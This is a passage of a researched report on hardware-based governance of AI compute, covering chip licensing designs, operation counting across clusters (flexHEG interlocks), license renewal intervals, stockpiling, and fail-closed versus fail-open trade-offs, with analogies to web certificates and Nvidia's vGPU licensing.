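
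Evidence from outside the chip can also help check its meter. At full power, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling. If their meters showed them mostly idle, the building's electricity meter would show whether that was plausible.

Petrie and Aarne favor using several independent sources for this reason. They add that how far a reading can be trusted depends on where the measurement happens and which components it relies on. If one piece of firmware collected all the readings, an attacker who replaced it could falsify them all.

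### What a total for each chip leaves out

Even a perfect operation meter would count only the total operations one chip performs. With the same 460,000 licenses, a company could train one very large model, serve an existing model to millions of users, or rent out its chips for thousands of unrelated jobs. A regulator worried about the most capable new models would want to treat these cases differently.

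A lower allowance doesn't solve this, because the owner can divide the work among more chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes hardware limits that would stop a computation once it reached a set number of operations, but notes that splitting up tasks could still get around them.

One way to tell training from other work is to look for patterns across several meters. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. The test took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who disguise their training runs. The software also becomes less accurate when developers spread training across several cloud providers.

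Petrie and Aarne describe two ways a developer could mislead a regulator who relied on ordinary accounting, even though the total for each chip would be correct. A company could say that 80 percent of its data center was serving models and 20 percent was training them, when it was using the whole facility for a single training run. It could also describe one long run as a series of unrelated runs.

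### Counting operations across a cluster

To fill this gap, Petrie and Aarne propose counting all the operations that could have contributed to a particular piece of data, such as a finished model, no matter which chips performed them. This method is part of their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG.

Each accelerator would have an interlock, a component on the path that data takes in and out of the chip. The interlock would keep a log of operation counts, with a separate entry for each accelerator that has contributed to the data.

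1. The operator turns every accelerator off and on again, which erases any data left in its memory.
2. Each interlock gives its own accelerator a new session number and starts that session's count at zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another one, its interlock puts a copy of the whole log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts, which must be the more recent.

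The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 operations, including A's 2,000, and A would add them to its own 2,000, for a total of 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

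During a long message, an accelerator could keep computing after its interlock had sent the log, then add the new results to the end of the message. The interlock would therefore add a margin to the count in advance and stop the message if the accelerator's further work exceeded that margin.

Data from outside the cluster is a harder problem. A developer could save a half-trained model, start a new session with the count at zero, and load the model again as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defenses that both use a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data.

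- **Audit.** An auditor inspects the data, for example to check that humans wrote it, and vouches for its hash. The interlock records the hashes of incoming data so that someone can later compare them with the auditor's list.
- **Delay.** The interlock accepts data only with evidence that it existed some time ago, such as a hash in an old entry on a public blockchain. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10<sup>27</sup> would have to restart nine times and wait a total of 27 months. (The paper says ten restarts and 30 months, which seems to count the first run as a restart.)

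A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop developers from secretly combining simultaneous runs, because chips that train together exchange data constantly. Small amounts of data, such as a user's question to a chatbot, could enter without an audit or a long delay as long as the interlock tracked how much had come in.

The method would reveal a difference in scale between training a model and serving it, though it doesn't identify training directly. Companies usually serve a model by running many copies on separate groups of chips. Each group would have its own log and would add little to the operations that went into the model itself. A large training run would combine the counts of every chip that took part.

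### The extra hardware

The log only combines counts from different accelerators, so each interlock still needs a trustworthy count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking it from performance counters, the program code or power use, so it would have the same weaknesses as those meters. A small secure computer, the guarantee processor, would check the log against the rules. A sealed enclosure would keep the owner from wiring around the interlock.

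The interlocks also need cryptography so that nobody can alter a log on its way between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic without dedicated circuits would take about 3 percent of its computing power. Network switches that do arithmetic on the data passing through them would need flexHEG hardware too.

The log is fairly small, at about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne compare this with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. Sending the log over a 100-gigabyte-per-second network link would still take about 0.3 milliseconds, which could slow down short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate points in the network could summarize the counts of whole groups if necessary.

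Petrie and Aarne suggest that one promising way to add an interlock to existing designs is to modify or replace the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the cluster. This would be easier than changing the chip, and the controller handles much less data than NVLink. But data that accelerators exchange directly over NVLink would bypass the controller, so the accelerators behind each controller would probably have to share an enclosure and count as a single unit.

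Ansari thinks a single enclosed processor would be easier to protect than Petrie's thousands of security blocks, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. Ansari also says nobody has worked out how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through such a processor. The encryption estimate covers only part of that loss.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects flexHEG to take several years and firmware licensing less than a year. Until flexHEG hardware is ready, an issuer that cares about the size of a training run would have to combine chip licenses with other evidence, such as developers' reports and cloud providers' records.

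## How long a license should last

A short license lets the issuer stop a chip soon after deciding to cut it off. But it also gives an honest owner less time to recover when a renewal fails to arrive, and it requires the issuer to sign more licenses. O'Gara and colleagues leave how much use each license should allow as an open research question, but a few simple formulas show how these benefits and drawbacks depend on each other.

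### Delay, outages and workload

Let T be the renewal interval and s the number of stored licenses per chip. For simplicity, we assume chips run all the time, so every allowance lasts equally long.

- **Delay after a refusal:** A chip can finish its current license and then use its stored ones, so it keeps running for up to (s + 1)T. With no stored licenses, it runs for T/2 on average, because the average refusal comes halfway through a license.
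- **Protection against outages:** An owner gets through an outage only if the remaining allowance outlasts it. The stored licenses guarantee a time of sT, and the current license adds somewhere between nothing and T.
- **Issuer's workload:** An issuer responsible for N chips has to sign N/T licenses per unit of time.

Suppose an issuer wants every chip to keep running through a week without renewals. With weekly licenses, each chip needs one in reserve and could run for up to 14 days after the issuer refused to renew. With daily licenses, each chip needs seven in reserve and could run for up to eight days. Hourly licenses would shorten that only to seven days and one hour, and the issuer would have to sign 24 times as many licenses as with daily ones. Very short licenses therefore gain little unless the issuer also reduces the reserve.

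All of these delays start when the issuer decides to refuse a license. If investigators need years to expose a smuggler's shell company, it hardly matters whether the chips then stop after a day or a week. The delay matters much more in an emergency. Petrie suggested in 2024 that regulators could withhold licenses broadly if a leading AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities, and in that case they might want chips to stop within days.

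### A fleet of 100,000 chips

The table applies the formulas to 100,000 chips with one license check each, as in Petrie's firmware design.

| Renewal interval | Licenses signed per day | Longest delay, none stored | Average delay, none stored | Longest delay, one stored | Licenses per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 1 day | 12 hours | 2 days | 1,825 |
| 7 days | 14,286 | 7 days | 3.5 days | 14 days | 261 |
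| 90 days | 1,111 | 90 days | 45 days | 180 days | 20 |

If these chips were H100s running at 40 percent of their peak, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them about 29 days. With daily licenses and no reserve, they could complete at most 3 percent of such a run after being refused a renewal. With weekly licenses they could complete about a quarter of it, and with 90-day licenses, three whole runs.

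Suppose the issuer is unavailable for three days, no chip has a stored license, and renewal dates are spread evenly across the fleet. With daily licenses, every chip's license would lapse within the first day. With weekly licenses, about 43,000 chips would lose their licenses before the issuer returned, and with 90-day licenses about 3,300 would. One stored license per chip would prevent these lapses for weekly and 90-day licenses. With daily licenses, each chip would need three stored, which would raise the longest delay before a refusal takes effect to four days.

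For this design the signing itself is easy. Even daily renewal requires only slightly more than one signature per second.

### The load from thousands of locks

Petrie's 2025 design needs a separate license for each security block. With 1,000 blocks per chip, renewing the licenses for 100,000 chips daily takes 100 million signatures, or about 1,160 per second. Weekly renewal would reduce this to about 165 per second. Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day, which doubles the daily figure. Having 10,000 blocks per chip would multiply the number of signatures by ten.

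The average also understates the capacity an issuer needs. A power failure erases every block's allowance, so a data center with 100,000 chips would need all 100 million licenses at once. An issuer that could sign only 1,160 per second would take a day to restart the data center. To restart it within an hour, the issuer would have to sign about 28,000 per second, and do so on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which Petrie wants it to keep its signing keys.

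No official could review licenses at this rate, but the issuer can make one decision about an owner and have its own computers sign licenses for all of that owner's chips until the decision changes. Petrie's 2024 paper describes immediate signing for chips that the regulator has already authorized. An issuer could, for example, review a company every three months and still renew the licenses for its chips daily.

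Computers can also check conditions at each renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making renewal depend on whether chips report their activity or location, or comply with built-in limits. Shorter licenses would make these checks more frequent.

### Hardware limits on short intervals

If the firmware design uses up one fuse bit per license, a chip with 100 spare bits can accept a new license only about once every 18 days over five years. A more efficient way of encoding the count would not allow more licenses, because each new value requires blowing at least one more fuse.

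The license interval cannot be much shorter unless the chip has more fuses or a shorter working life. With only ten spare bits, each license would have to last six months.

Petrie's sample license lasts about six days, so successive licenses would use up 100 bits in less than two years. He recognizes the general problem and suggests putting a larger allowance into each license, but the issuer's refusals would then take longer to take effect.

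Restarts make the limit tighter, because the chip loses whatever remains of its current license. With 18-day licenses and a restart every month, a chip would use two licenses a month, the second for only 12 days. It would reach its hundredth license after 50 months instead of 60.

Over five years, daily licenses would need 1,825 of the 2,000 bits that Petrie's 2025 paper allows, leaving enough for about one restart every ten days.

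The blocks without cryptography have a different limit, because each license reveals part of their secret. Petrie's monthly schedule allows for about 100 licenses in five years. With daily renewal, a block would use 100 licenses in just over three months and could reveal half of its secret.

A chip could contain both daily and monthly blocks. The daily blocks would determine how soon the chip stopped after a refusal, since it could not work properly without them. The monthly blocks would matter only if an attacker had defeated the daily ones.

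Blocks that generate random nonces avoid both limits. They can renew as often as the issuer and the data center can exchange messages.

### Stockpiling

A reserve of 12 weekly licenses would keep a compliant company running through a 12-week outage, but it would also let a company that had broken the rules keep training for up to 13 weeks after being refused a new license.

A chip can build up a reserve of licenses without any deception. Suppose an issuer sends each chip a license every week, and each license grants enough clock cycles for a week of constant use. A chip that runs half the time uses one license every two weeks. After a year it has 26 in reserve, enough for six months of constant use.

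Petrie's remedy is for the issuer to send more licenses only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. In the firmware design, the attestation needs to include only the highest license number the chip has used. If that number is 17 and the issuer has sent licenses up to number 20, at most three can still work, because the chip accepts licenses only in rising order. The issuer can then send just enough to restore the agreed reserve.

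A chip that restarts often uses more license numbers. With the same report, the issuer could replace those numbers without giving extra licenses to owners who only claim to have had power failures.

This remedy limits the reserve but doesn't remove the conflict, because the agreed reserve still delays the effect of a refusal. The chip also records a license as used as soon as that license starts, so nearly all of license 17 might remain. With three more in storage, the chip could run for almost four intervals.

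An owner who extracted the chip's private key could also falsely report that the chip had used licenses it was saving. The issuer could limit the damage by also tracking calendar time. A chip cannot use more than one week of running time per week, so a request for much more than that would look suspicious regardless of the attestation. False reports would mainly help owners whose chips were idle or who falsely reported restarts.

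An expiry date on each license would limit stockpiling more directly, at the cost of adding a secure clock to the chip.

Random nonces prevent an owner from stockpiling license files, but the owner could still build up a reserve inside the chip. In Petrie's main 2025 design, each valid license adds to the block's meter, and he does not describe an upper limit. An owner who renewed day-long licenses every hour would gain 23 hours of reserve each time. Capping the meter would prevent this, as would limiting how many licenses the issuer signs for each owner.

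*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to usage records. Chips would periodically send out certificates accounting for their computing, and would lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrived in time. This would restrict owners who withheld records, but a lost confirmation would also restrict an honest owner, so the time limit involves the same trade-off as a renewal interval.

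### The intervals that proposals name

Proposals give much more detail on how a license works than on how long it should last. CNAS (2024) calls for a "periodically renewed license key", and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a license for a fixed number of operations or a fixed clock time.

The intervals in Petrie's two papers range from half a day to a month, but most are assumptions for working out hardware requirements. His clearest advice is to allow several days in case of a network failure. For an emergency brake, that suggests daily renewal with a reserve of a few days. For export controls, where detection is slow anyway, weekly or monthly renewal would probably work almost as well.

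### Expiring rules and disagreements among signers

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss an interval of three months, but for firmware updates rather than chip licenses. They imagine an agreement in which major states or groups of states, called approvers, write shared rules for AI development into the firmware of flexHEG devices. Every approver must sign each update. Each update specifies how long it lasts, and the owner must install newer firmware before that time runs out, as measured by a clock in the device.

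Expiry is meant to make everyone adopt the current rules. Without a deadline, one state could wait until all the others had installed a stricter update, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that licenses last about one month for the first versions of the firmware, so that programmers can fix errors quickly, and longer once the firmware is stable. They might shorten them again if AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

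A three-month lifetime can delay a new rule by up to three months, just as a three-month license can delay the effect of a refusal to renew. In that time, 100,000 H100s could finish three training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each under the old rules, unless their owners updated early.

Deadlines also mean that every device could lock down if the approvers cannot agree on the next update. One approver could use the threat of a lockdown to demand concessions. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to stop everyone else's chips.

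Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group extend the life of the current update. Changing the rules would require every approver, but extending the existing rules might require only a majority, or even one approver.

The lower threshold allows a different kind of cheating. All the approvers might sign a stricter update, after which one of them secretly signs an extension of the old version for its own data centers. Devices running the old version would have no way of knowing that a newer one existed. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies:

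- **More signatures:** The agreement could require a larger share of approvers for an extension. But if there are only three approvers and an extension needs two, any two of them can block it and make demands of the third.
- **Attestation:** Devices could prove which firmware they run and refuse to return to an older version. An owner might still claim that some chips had been lost in transit after moving them to a secret data center.
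- **Protected signing keys:** Each approver's key could sit inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

Chip licenses could use a similar division. A full quorum could sign ordinary licenses, while a smaller one could sign short emergency licenses when a member is unavailable. Ansari lists how to handle unresponsive signers as an open question for systems in which several parties jointly control training runs.

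The signers would hold emergency licenses in reserve. Their advantage over stored licenses is that an owner could not use them after a refusal unless enough signers agreed. A small group could still secretly sign them for a favored owner. But each license names one chip, so the damage might be easier to contain than with an extension that worked on any device running the old firmware.

### What web certificates can teach

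The best-documented experience with shortening expiry periods comes from web certificates. A web certificate is a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. An organization called a certificate authority signs it, and a visitor's browser checks the signature and expiry date before trusting the site.

In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of new certificates from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five authorities voted in favor, none voted against and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favor (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The maximum will fall to 200 days on March 15, 2026, 100 days on March 15, 2027, and 47 days on March 15, 2029 (Helme, *shorter certificates are coming*). Some users will have to move faster, including UW–Madison, whose certificates will last at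 most 90 days from December 31, 2026, because of Google Chrome's policies for certificate authorities (UW–Madison, *SSL/TLS Certificate*, 2025).

One reason for the change is that expiry is more reliable than revocation, and the case for expiring chip licenses is very similar. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate early, and in some circumstances must do so within 24 hours, but they do not always act on time. Browsers also have to look up the revocation through a separate service that may be slow or unavailable. The ballot calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison. It also notes that the information in a certificate becomes less dependable with age. The same is true of an issuer's records of who owns a chip and where it is.

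The ballot separately limits how long an authority can reuse evidence. By the end of the schedule, a certificate can last 47 days, but an authority can reuse its check that the applicant controls the website for only ten days. An issuer of chip licenses could likewise set one interval for renewals and another for location reports or inspections.

The gradual schedule could also work for chips. The first version of the web rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, and later versions shortened this in steps. The ballot sets dates years ahead to give website operators time to prepare, and its supporters expect shorter lifetimes to encourage better tools for automatic renewal. A chip issuer could start with 90-day licenses and move to weekly ones once its own systems have proved reliable. The web has some experience with intervals this short, because its rules include an optional class of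 certificates whose maximum lifetime falls from ten days to seven.

But the ballot covers certificates for servers on the public internet, where software can request renewals automatically. An air-gapped data center would need someone to carry the files in, so its shortest practical license would depend on how often someone could do this.

Website operators can also switch to one of many other certificate authorities if theirs has an outage or refuses a request. A chip accepts licenses only from the issuer or quorum whose public keys it contains, so its owner needs a larger reserve for the same protection.

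A chip owner also has more opportunity to cheat than a website operator, who cannot change the clock or the checking software in a visitor's browser. The chip owner physically possesses the device that checks the license, so the web's success with expiry dates is little evidence that a chip's meter or clock would resist tampering.

An expired website certificate has milder consequences than a lapsed chip license might. Visitors see a warning in their browsers, but the server keeps running.

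## What happens when no renewal arrives: stopping, slowing or running on

A fail-open chip would keep computing after its license ran out, as a website can keep running after its certificate expires, perhaps while warning its owner or reporting the lapse to the issuer. A fail-closed chip stops until it receives a valid license, as in both of Petrie's designs. O'Gara and colleagues also mention reduced operation, in which the chip runs at lower speed or with some functions off.

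### Four chips without a license

Suppose four chips have used up their allowances and received no new license. A smuggler has stolen one. Another belongs to a company that has followed every rule, but the issuer's servers are down. A third runs software that reads scans at a hospital, where a construction crew has just cut the network cable. The last belongs to a company that broke the rules, so the issuer has refused to renew its license.

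| | Fail-closed | Reduced operation | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen chip | Stops | Does some work for the thief | Works normally for the thief |
| Compliant owner, issuer offline | Stops through no fault of the owner | Slows down through no fault of the owner | Keeps working |
| Hospital service | Stops unless the hospital has a backup | Continues, perhaps too slowly to be useful | Keeps working |
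| Owner refused on purpose | Stops | Loses some capacity | Keeps working; the issuer needs some other penalty |

No single response is right in all four cases. Ideally, a chip would stop for the thief and the rule-breaker and keep running for the other two, but it can't tell the cases apart because in each one its meter is at zero and it has no valid license.

The issuer could sign explicit refusals, so that a chip stopped after a refusal but kept running during an outage. However, a rule-breaking company would not pass the refusal on to its chip. A signed outage notice would not help much either, because a chip that kept running on the notice would in effect be treating it as a license, and the issuer would need a working signing system to produce it.

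A chip also can't detect that it is in a hospital, and any owner could claim to run one. The issuer can check that claim, but only in advance. It could then give the hospital longer licenses or a larger reserve than other owners get.

### The case for stopping

A fail-open license, which lets the chip keep running when no renewal arrives, gives up the main advantage of expiry. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview of the flexHEG proposal, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider an expiring license the only reliable remote off switch, because an owner can block any other signal. With a fail-open license, an owner who expects a refusal can unplug the network cable and keep using the chip.

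Web browsers have the same weakness. When a browser checked whether a certificate authority had revoked a certificate and the authority's server didn't answer, the browser usually loaded the page anyway, because these servers failed too often to justify blocking the page. In February 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, pointed out that an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block this check too. He announced that Chrome would stop checking online and would instead receive lists of revoked certificates through its update system.

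Chip licensing is a harder problem because an owner whom the issuer has refused wants the check to fail, whereas a browser's user generally wants it to work. The owner also has the chip, the cable and plenty of time.

Fail-open licenses could still put some pressure on a company with a known data center, because it would have to explain to inspectors why it had stopped renewing, but they would put almost none on a smuggler.

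Slowing a chip whose license has lapsed would do more against smuggling than letting it run on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that a chip could deactivate or limit its functions after moving to an unauthorized area. They aim to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to achieve perfect security. If a lapse cut performance by 80 percent, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 2,000. Buyers would spend five times as much on hardware for each unit of computing, which could ruin a smuggler's business. But a government with enough money could make up the difference by buying more chips.

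### One failed renewal in a large job

The main argument against fail-closed chips is that any fault that prevents a renewal also causes an outage. O'Gara and colleagues raise a similar concern about tamper sensors, because false alarms that are rare on any one chip could still cause serious trouble in a cluster of thousands. Large training jobs are especially vulnerable because their chips work in step, so losing one chip usually interrupts the whole job.

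If each renewal independently has a chance *p* of failing, say 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in a round of *n* renewals is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

- **16,384 chips with one license each:** about 15 percent.
- **100,000 chips with one license each:** about 63 percent.
- **16,384 chips with 1,000 security blocks each:** almost 100 percent, with about 164 failed blocks per round on average.

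With daily renewal, the 16,384-chip job would lose a chip about once a week, much less often than large jobs already do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of them. The job regularly saved its progress and restarted from the last save, and Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent useful training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

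Over 54 days, daily renewals with this failure rate would add about nine interruptions to Meta's 419, an increase of 2 percent. Hourly renewals would add about 212, an increase of about 50 percent. So independent failures are tolerable at the renewal intervals that proposals discuss, provided the failure rate is this low, which nobody has measured because nobody has run such a system.

Petrie's thousands of security blocks would need to be far more reliable. To keep the chance of an interruption at 15 percent with 1,000 blocks per chip, each block's renewal could fail at most once in 100 million attempts. A lapsed block could also be harder to notice than a stopped chip, because the rest of the chip may keep running and produce wrong results. To avoid spoiling a training run, the chip would have to report an error as soon as any block lapsed.

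Stored licenses nearly eliminate stoppages from independent renewal failures. With one license in reserve, a chip stops only if two renewals in a row fail. If those failures are also independent, the chance is 1 in 10 billion per chip, and the 16,384-chip job would lose a chip in only about one round in 600,000. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because a broken cable that blocks one renewal will probably block the next one too.

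### When every renewal fails together

Now suppose the chips never fail to renew individually, but each round has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault at the issuer that blocks every renewal. The average number of chips affected is still about 0.16 per round, but the damage is very different. An operator can replace one failed chip with a spare, but a fault at the issuer blocks renewals for all 16,384 chips, the spares, and every other data center that relies on the same issuer. Retrying doesn't help until someone repairs the fault.

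A large job with no reserve could stop almost immediately. If 16,384 chips renew weekly at evenly spaced times, one of them needs a new license every 37 seconds. The job would halt within a minute of the issuer going offline, although most of its chips would still have days of allowance left. The operator could renew all the chips at the same moment, which would give the job three and a half days on average. But an outage might begin just before the renewal, so a reserve gives better protection.

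#### Two expired certificates

On December 6, 2018, mobile networks in several countries lost service, including O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. Ericsson, which had supplied the equipment, found that the main cause was an expired certificate in two versions of the software that manages mobile data connections. SoftBank reported that the fault affected its switching equipment in both Tokyo and Osaka, so having two sites did not protect it. The company restored service by returning to an older version of the software.

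Owners of licensed chips might not be able to return to older firmware, because rollback protection exists to prevent it. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by accepting the previous version for a while after each update, unless that version had a known security flaw. But attackers would then have longer to exploit any flaw that nobody has reported yet.

In May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used to sign add-ons for its Firefox browser expired. Firefox could no longer verify installed add-ons, so it began to disable them. It checked add-ons about once a day, at different times for different users, so Mozilla had a chance to limit the damage. Mozilla first sent out a change that suspended the check for users whose add-ons still worked, and then sent a replacement certificate. It distributed both fixes through a system for testing new features, so users who had turned that system off had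 to wait for another fix.

In both cases the expiry date had been set long in advance, and no attacker was involved. Mozilla's recovery depended on a second way to reach its users. An issuer would not have one for an air-gapped data center unless someone carried the fix in.

#### Lost and stolen keys

An issuer that loses its signing key cannot sign any more licenses. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is a permanent part of the circuit, so an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable the chips. The firmware design keeps its public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could recover by sending out an update with a new one, as long as the manufacturer's own signing key had survived.

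Petrie recommends encrypted backups of the issuer's key in several distant places, strict control over who can enter those places, and tamper-resistant hardware to store and use the key. Each backup makes the key harder to lose but gives thieves another copy to look for. After a theft, the issuer could not replace a public key that is part of the chip's circuit.

A quorum reduces both risks. If any three of five key holders can sign a license, the system still works if two keys are lost, and a thief needs to steal three. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft does not unlock them all. This should limit the damage from a lost key too.

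The size of the quorum also affects how often licensing stops. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that need signatures from all of a group of governments, from a majority, or from any one of them. Suppose there are five signers and each is independently offline 1 percent of the time. If all five have to sign, the system is unavailable about 5 percent of the time. If any three are enough, it is unavailable only about 0.001 percent of the time. Requiring just one signature would be more reliable still, but a thief would then need only one key. (A signer can also be absent on purpose, which a low threshold helps with as well.)

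An issuer might also close down. In 2016 the smart-home company Nest ended the service behind its Revolv hubs, and the devices customers had bought stopped working. A manufacturer that issues chip licenses could go bankrupt or lose interest in an old product, so a licensing law would need to specify who takes over its keys.

#### Attacks on the renewal system

An attacker can also stop chips without access to any keys, by overloading the issuer's servers or cutting the connection to them. Petrie suggests using licenses that last several days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

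These measures work well against a cut cable. The attacker has to keep the owner disconnected for longer than the remaining allowance lasts, and a courier can end the disruption at any time by delivering a renewal. The measures work less well when the issuer is offline, because there is no new renewal to deliver. Only the remaining allowance, stored licenses or a second signing site would then keep the chips running.

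The main version of the 2025 design depends more on emergency delivery, because chip owners cannot store license files. If a disconnected site also lost power, all its chips would stay off until the courier returned.

Conditions on renewal give attackers more targets. If the issuer requires recent proof of a chip's location, an attack on the servers that measure location can also block renewals. O'Gara and colleagues list such attacks among the threats to location checks. They also note that slow replies make a location less certain, and that a regulator might respond by assuming the worst. An attacker could then cause a compliant company to lose its licenses merely by delaying its traffic.

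Petrie suggests that security blocks include detectors that reset the allowance when they pick up the kind of electrical interference attackers use to skip a check. Someone who got close enough to a rival's chips could cause such interference to shut them down. Petrie's goals do include ensuring that the blocks give no one a way to prevent legitimate use.

### Slowing down in steps

Nvidia already sells GPU software that loses performance without a license. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one physical computer) share a GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server when it starts.

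Nvidia used to be stricter about missing licenses. According to an older edition of its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed virtual GPU started with its display limited to 3 frames per second and could not use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general computation, including AI, on its GPUs. The edition for version 16 describes a more gradual approach.

| Time since start without a license | What happens |
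|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | Full performance |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | 15 frames per second; CUDA programs slow down |
| Over 24 hours | 3 frames per second; CUDA stops working |

Full performance returns once the machine gets a license, although some programs may need to restart. Licenses last one day by default, but an administrator can set any period from ten minutes to a week. In a sample log from the guide, a machine fails to reach the license server six times and then gets its license 71 seconds after the first failure. The older rule would have disabled CUDA during that time, while under the newer one the user would not have noticed the delay.

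The first 20 minutes are a grace period, a time in which a device keeps working without a license. A grace period helps a thief as much as a longer license would. With a seven-day license and a one-day grace period, a chip could keep working for eight days after a refusal. Honest owners benefit more from this arrangement than from an eight-day license, as long as the chip warns them when the grace period begins, because they then know that something has gone wrong while they still have time to fix it.

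Nvidia's steps would have to change to work against smugglers. The timer starts when the virtual machine starts, so a user could apparently get another 20 minutes of full performance by restarting it. A licensed chip would have to store how much of its grace period it had used and keep that record even after losing power, which takes the same kind of protected memory as a record of used licenses. Nvidia can use a weaker system because its customers are bound by contracts, and for some uses of the software it relies on the contract alone.

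NVIDIA's experience shows how often licensing can fail for ordinary reasons. In November 2026, its list of known issues included failures after driver upgrades, failures when a network used a proxy server, and a license request that timed out. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), a virtual machine that shuts down abruptly doesn't return its license, which then stays unavailable to other machines for seven days. If this happens often enough, the license server runs out of licenses.

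Nvidia recommends shorter licenses, so that abandoned ones become available sooner. Petrie advises the opposite for network failures, because Nvidia's customers draw licenses from a shared pool, whereas each chip license works on only one chip. But the same kind of shortage could occur if an issuer capped the number of licenses per owner and the owner's chips kept restarting.

#### Slowing some work more than other work

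Nvidia's approach slows everything a CUDA program does. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow some AI work more than other work. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100 GPU, they restricted parts of the chip's memory system while it ran calculations from language models. They separately tested the prefill phase, in which a model processes the user's question, and the decode phase, in which it generates the answer piece by piece.

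Cutting one of the chip's caches to an eighth of its size slowed prefill by 80 percent but had almost no effect on decode. Making the same cache take eight times as long to respond slowed decode by 80 percent and left prefill almost unchanged. The researchers estimate that these restrictions would need fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. After a change, the chip's performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles per second.

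Ma and colleagues did not test training, but it probably behaves more like prefill, since both involve multiplying large matrices. If so, reducing the cache when a license lapses would greatly slow training, while a hospital's chatbot would take longer to read a patient's file but still write its answers at normal speed.

A determined owner might recover some of the lost speed by rewriting the software to use less cache. The simulation used code that was highly optimized but not designed to get around the restriction. The researchers also assume that attackers cannot alter the circuits, but Petrie expects a well-funded smuggler to try.

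They leave open what would trigger the slowdown. One option they give is a signed message from an outside authority, but the chip's owner could block it. Triggering the slowdown when a license lapses would avoid this problem.

### Uses that continue without a license

Petrie and colleagues would let a flexHEG device fall back on a baseline ruleset when its license expires. This is a fixed list of uses that the device always allows. They compare it to a bill of rights, because it limits how much power an issuer has over owners. The list could include two kinds of use:

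- **Small clusters.** The device would keep working if it could confirm that it belonged to a cluster too small to do anything highly dangerous. It would also have to confirm that the cluster had only a slow connection to the outside, since otherwise an owner could join many small clusters into a large one.
- **Approved programs.** Authorities could sign particular programs as safe, such as a certain AI model with certain safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. The device would run these even in a large cluster.

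A baseline ruleset would help with all four chips in the earlier table. The hospital's scan reader could keep running, either because its cluster was small or because authorities had approved the model. The compliant company would have to pause its large training runs during an outage but could keep serving approved models to customers. The rule-breaker and the thief could no longer train large models and would keep only the permitted uses. Petrie and colleagues accept that such users could still run small clusters, because people who want a small amount of unrestricted computing can always get it elsewhere.

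The limit on connections may become less reliable. If developers learn to train large models over slow links, an owner could split a job among many clusters that each satisfied the baseline ruleset. The permitted connection speed would then have to be very low, which would also restrict honest users.

Petrie and colleagues suggest authorities could approve most popular models, so that most chips serving AI models would never need a license. Owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. An issuer's outage would then delay research without cutting off the services people use every day.

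The fallback could also make agreements between states easier. Aarne and Petrie expect that expiry would do much less damage if most uses other than research and development could continue, so states would not need a separate way to extend old rules. States might also accept majority decisions on new rules, since an outvoted state could fall back on the baseline ruleset. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

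The biggest drawback is that a guarantee nobody can take away is also hard to correct. An owner who benefits from a loophole in the baseline ruleset has no reason to install an update that closes it, and the usual way to force updates is to let the old version expire. Approved models pose a similar risk, because researchers may discover years later that one is dangerous. It also matters who can grant approvals, because a state that could approve its own programs could exempt itself from rules it had agreed to.

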